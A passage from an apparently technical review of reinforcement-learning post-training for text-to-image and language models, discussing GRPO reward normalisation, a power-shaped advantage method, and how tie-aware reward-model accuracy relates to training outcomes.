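Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, change the division itself. They give the example of four images with rewards of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and four others with 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. GRPO assigns both groups the same advantages, from −1.342 to 1.342, although the second group's differences are a tenth of the size and may be noise. Their method subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. It then raises the size of each difference to a power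 above one:

$$A_i = \text{sign}(\Delta r_i)\,|\Delta r_i|^{1+\gamma}$$

where Δr_i is the reward minus the group mean. With γ = 1, a difference ten times smaller gives a signal a hundred times weaker. To keep the updates a manageable size, they divide by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch of prompts, so groups with small differences still count for less.

On FLUX.1 Dev, ordinary training with DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54, while the new method raised it to 0.67. But on the longer prompts of UniGenBench++, both methods lowered the score, from 69.22 to 65.72 with ordinary training and to 68.32 with the new method. The new method both changes the division and adds the power, so the comparison doesn't show how much the division alone contributed.

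In a text experiment, *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared training with and without dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. With a Bradley-Terry style reward, leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. The paper treats the variance of the rewards in a group as the sum of real differences and noise. When the answers in a group are equally good, all of the variance is noise, and the division scales that noise up to the size of a real difference. The division made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

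### Which accuracy suits which use

For best-of-N selection, ties-excluded accuracy with half credit for the model's own ties is a better guide than ties-included accuracy. Ties-included accuracy would penalise the model for preferring one of two equally good images, although choosing either does no harm.

Ties-included accuracy is more relevant for reinforcement learning, where the scores of equal responses matter, but only if training uses the size of the score differences. Suppose a reward model scores equally good images 0.02 apart and scores the better image 0.8 higher in every other pair. With a suitable threshold, its ties-included accuracy is 100%, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can still make the 0.02 difference as strong a training signal as the 0.8 difference.

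To benefit from such a model, the developer could drop the division or skip any group whose scores all differ by no more than the tie threshold. Sun and colleagues also suggest filtering out prompts whose outputs get nearly the same reward. Tie calibration could provide the cut-off if the developer fits it on outputs from the generator being trained.

If the division stays, the direction of the small differences matters more than their size. A tester could take pairs that people called ties and count how often the reward model scores the more saturated image higher. A result near 50% would suggest harmless noise on that feature, while 90% would suggest that training will push the generator towards saturated colours. Existing tie labels are enough for this test, but neither accuracy figure measures this bias.

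None of these studies tests whether ties-included accuracy predicts training results better than ties-excluded accuracy. Hu and colleagues couldn't test this with their benchmark because they removed the human ties. Lian and colleagues come closest. They found that training a reward model on ties between good videos improved the generator, but they compared only three training methods.

Liu and colleagues already have two reward models suited to such a test, one trained with ties and one without. The two pick the video with better motion about equally often, but their accuracies differ by five points when ties count. To find out whether that difference matters, one could train the same generator with each model, with and without the division, and ask people to compare the videos. Establishing whether accuracy with or without ties predicts better in general would take many more reward models.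 Even with 17, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.84.
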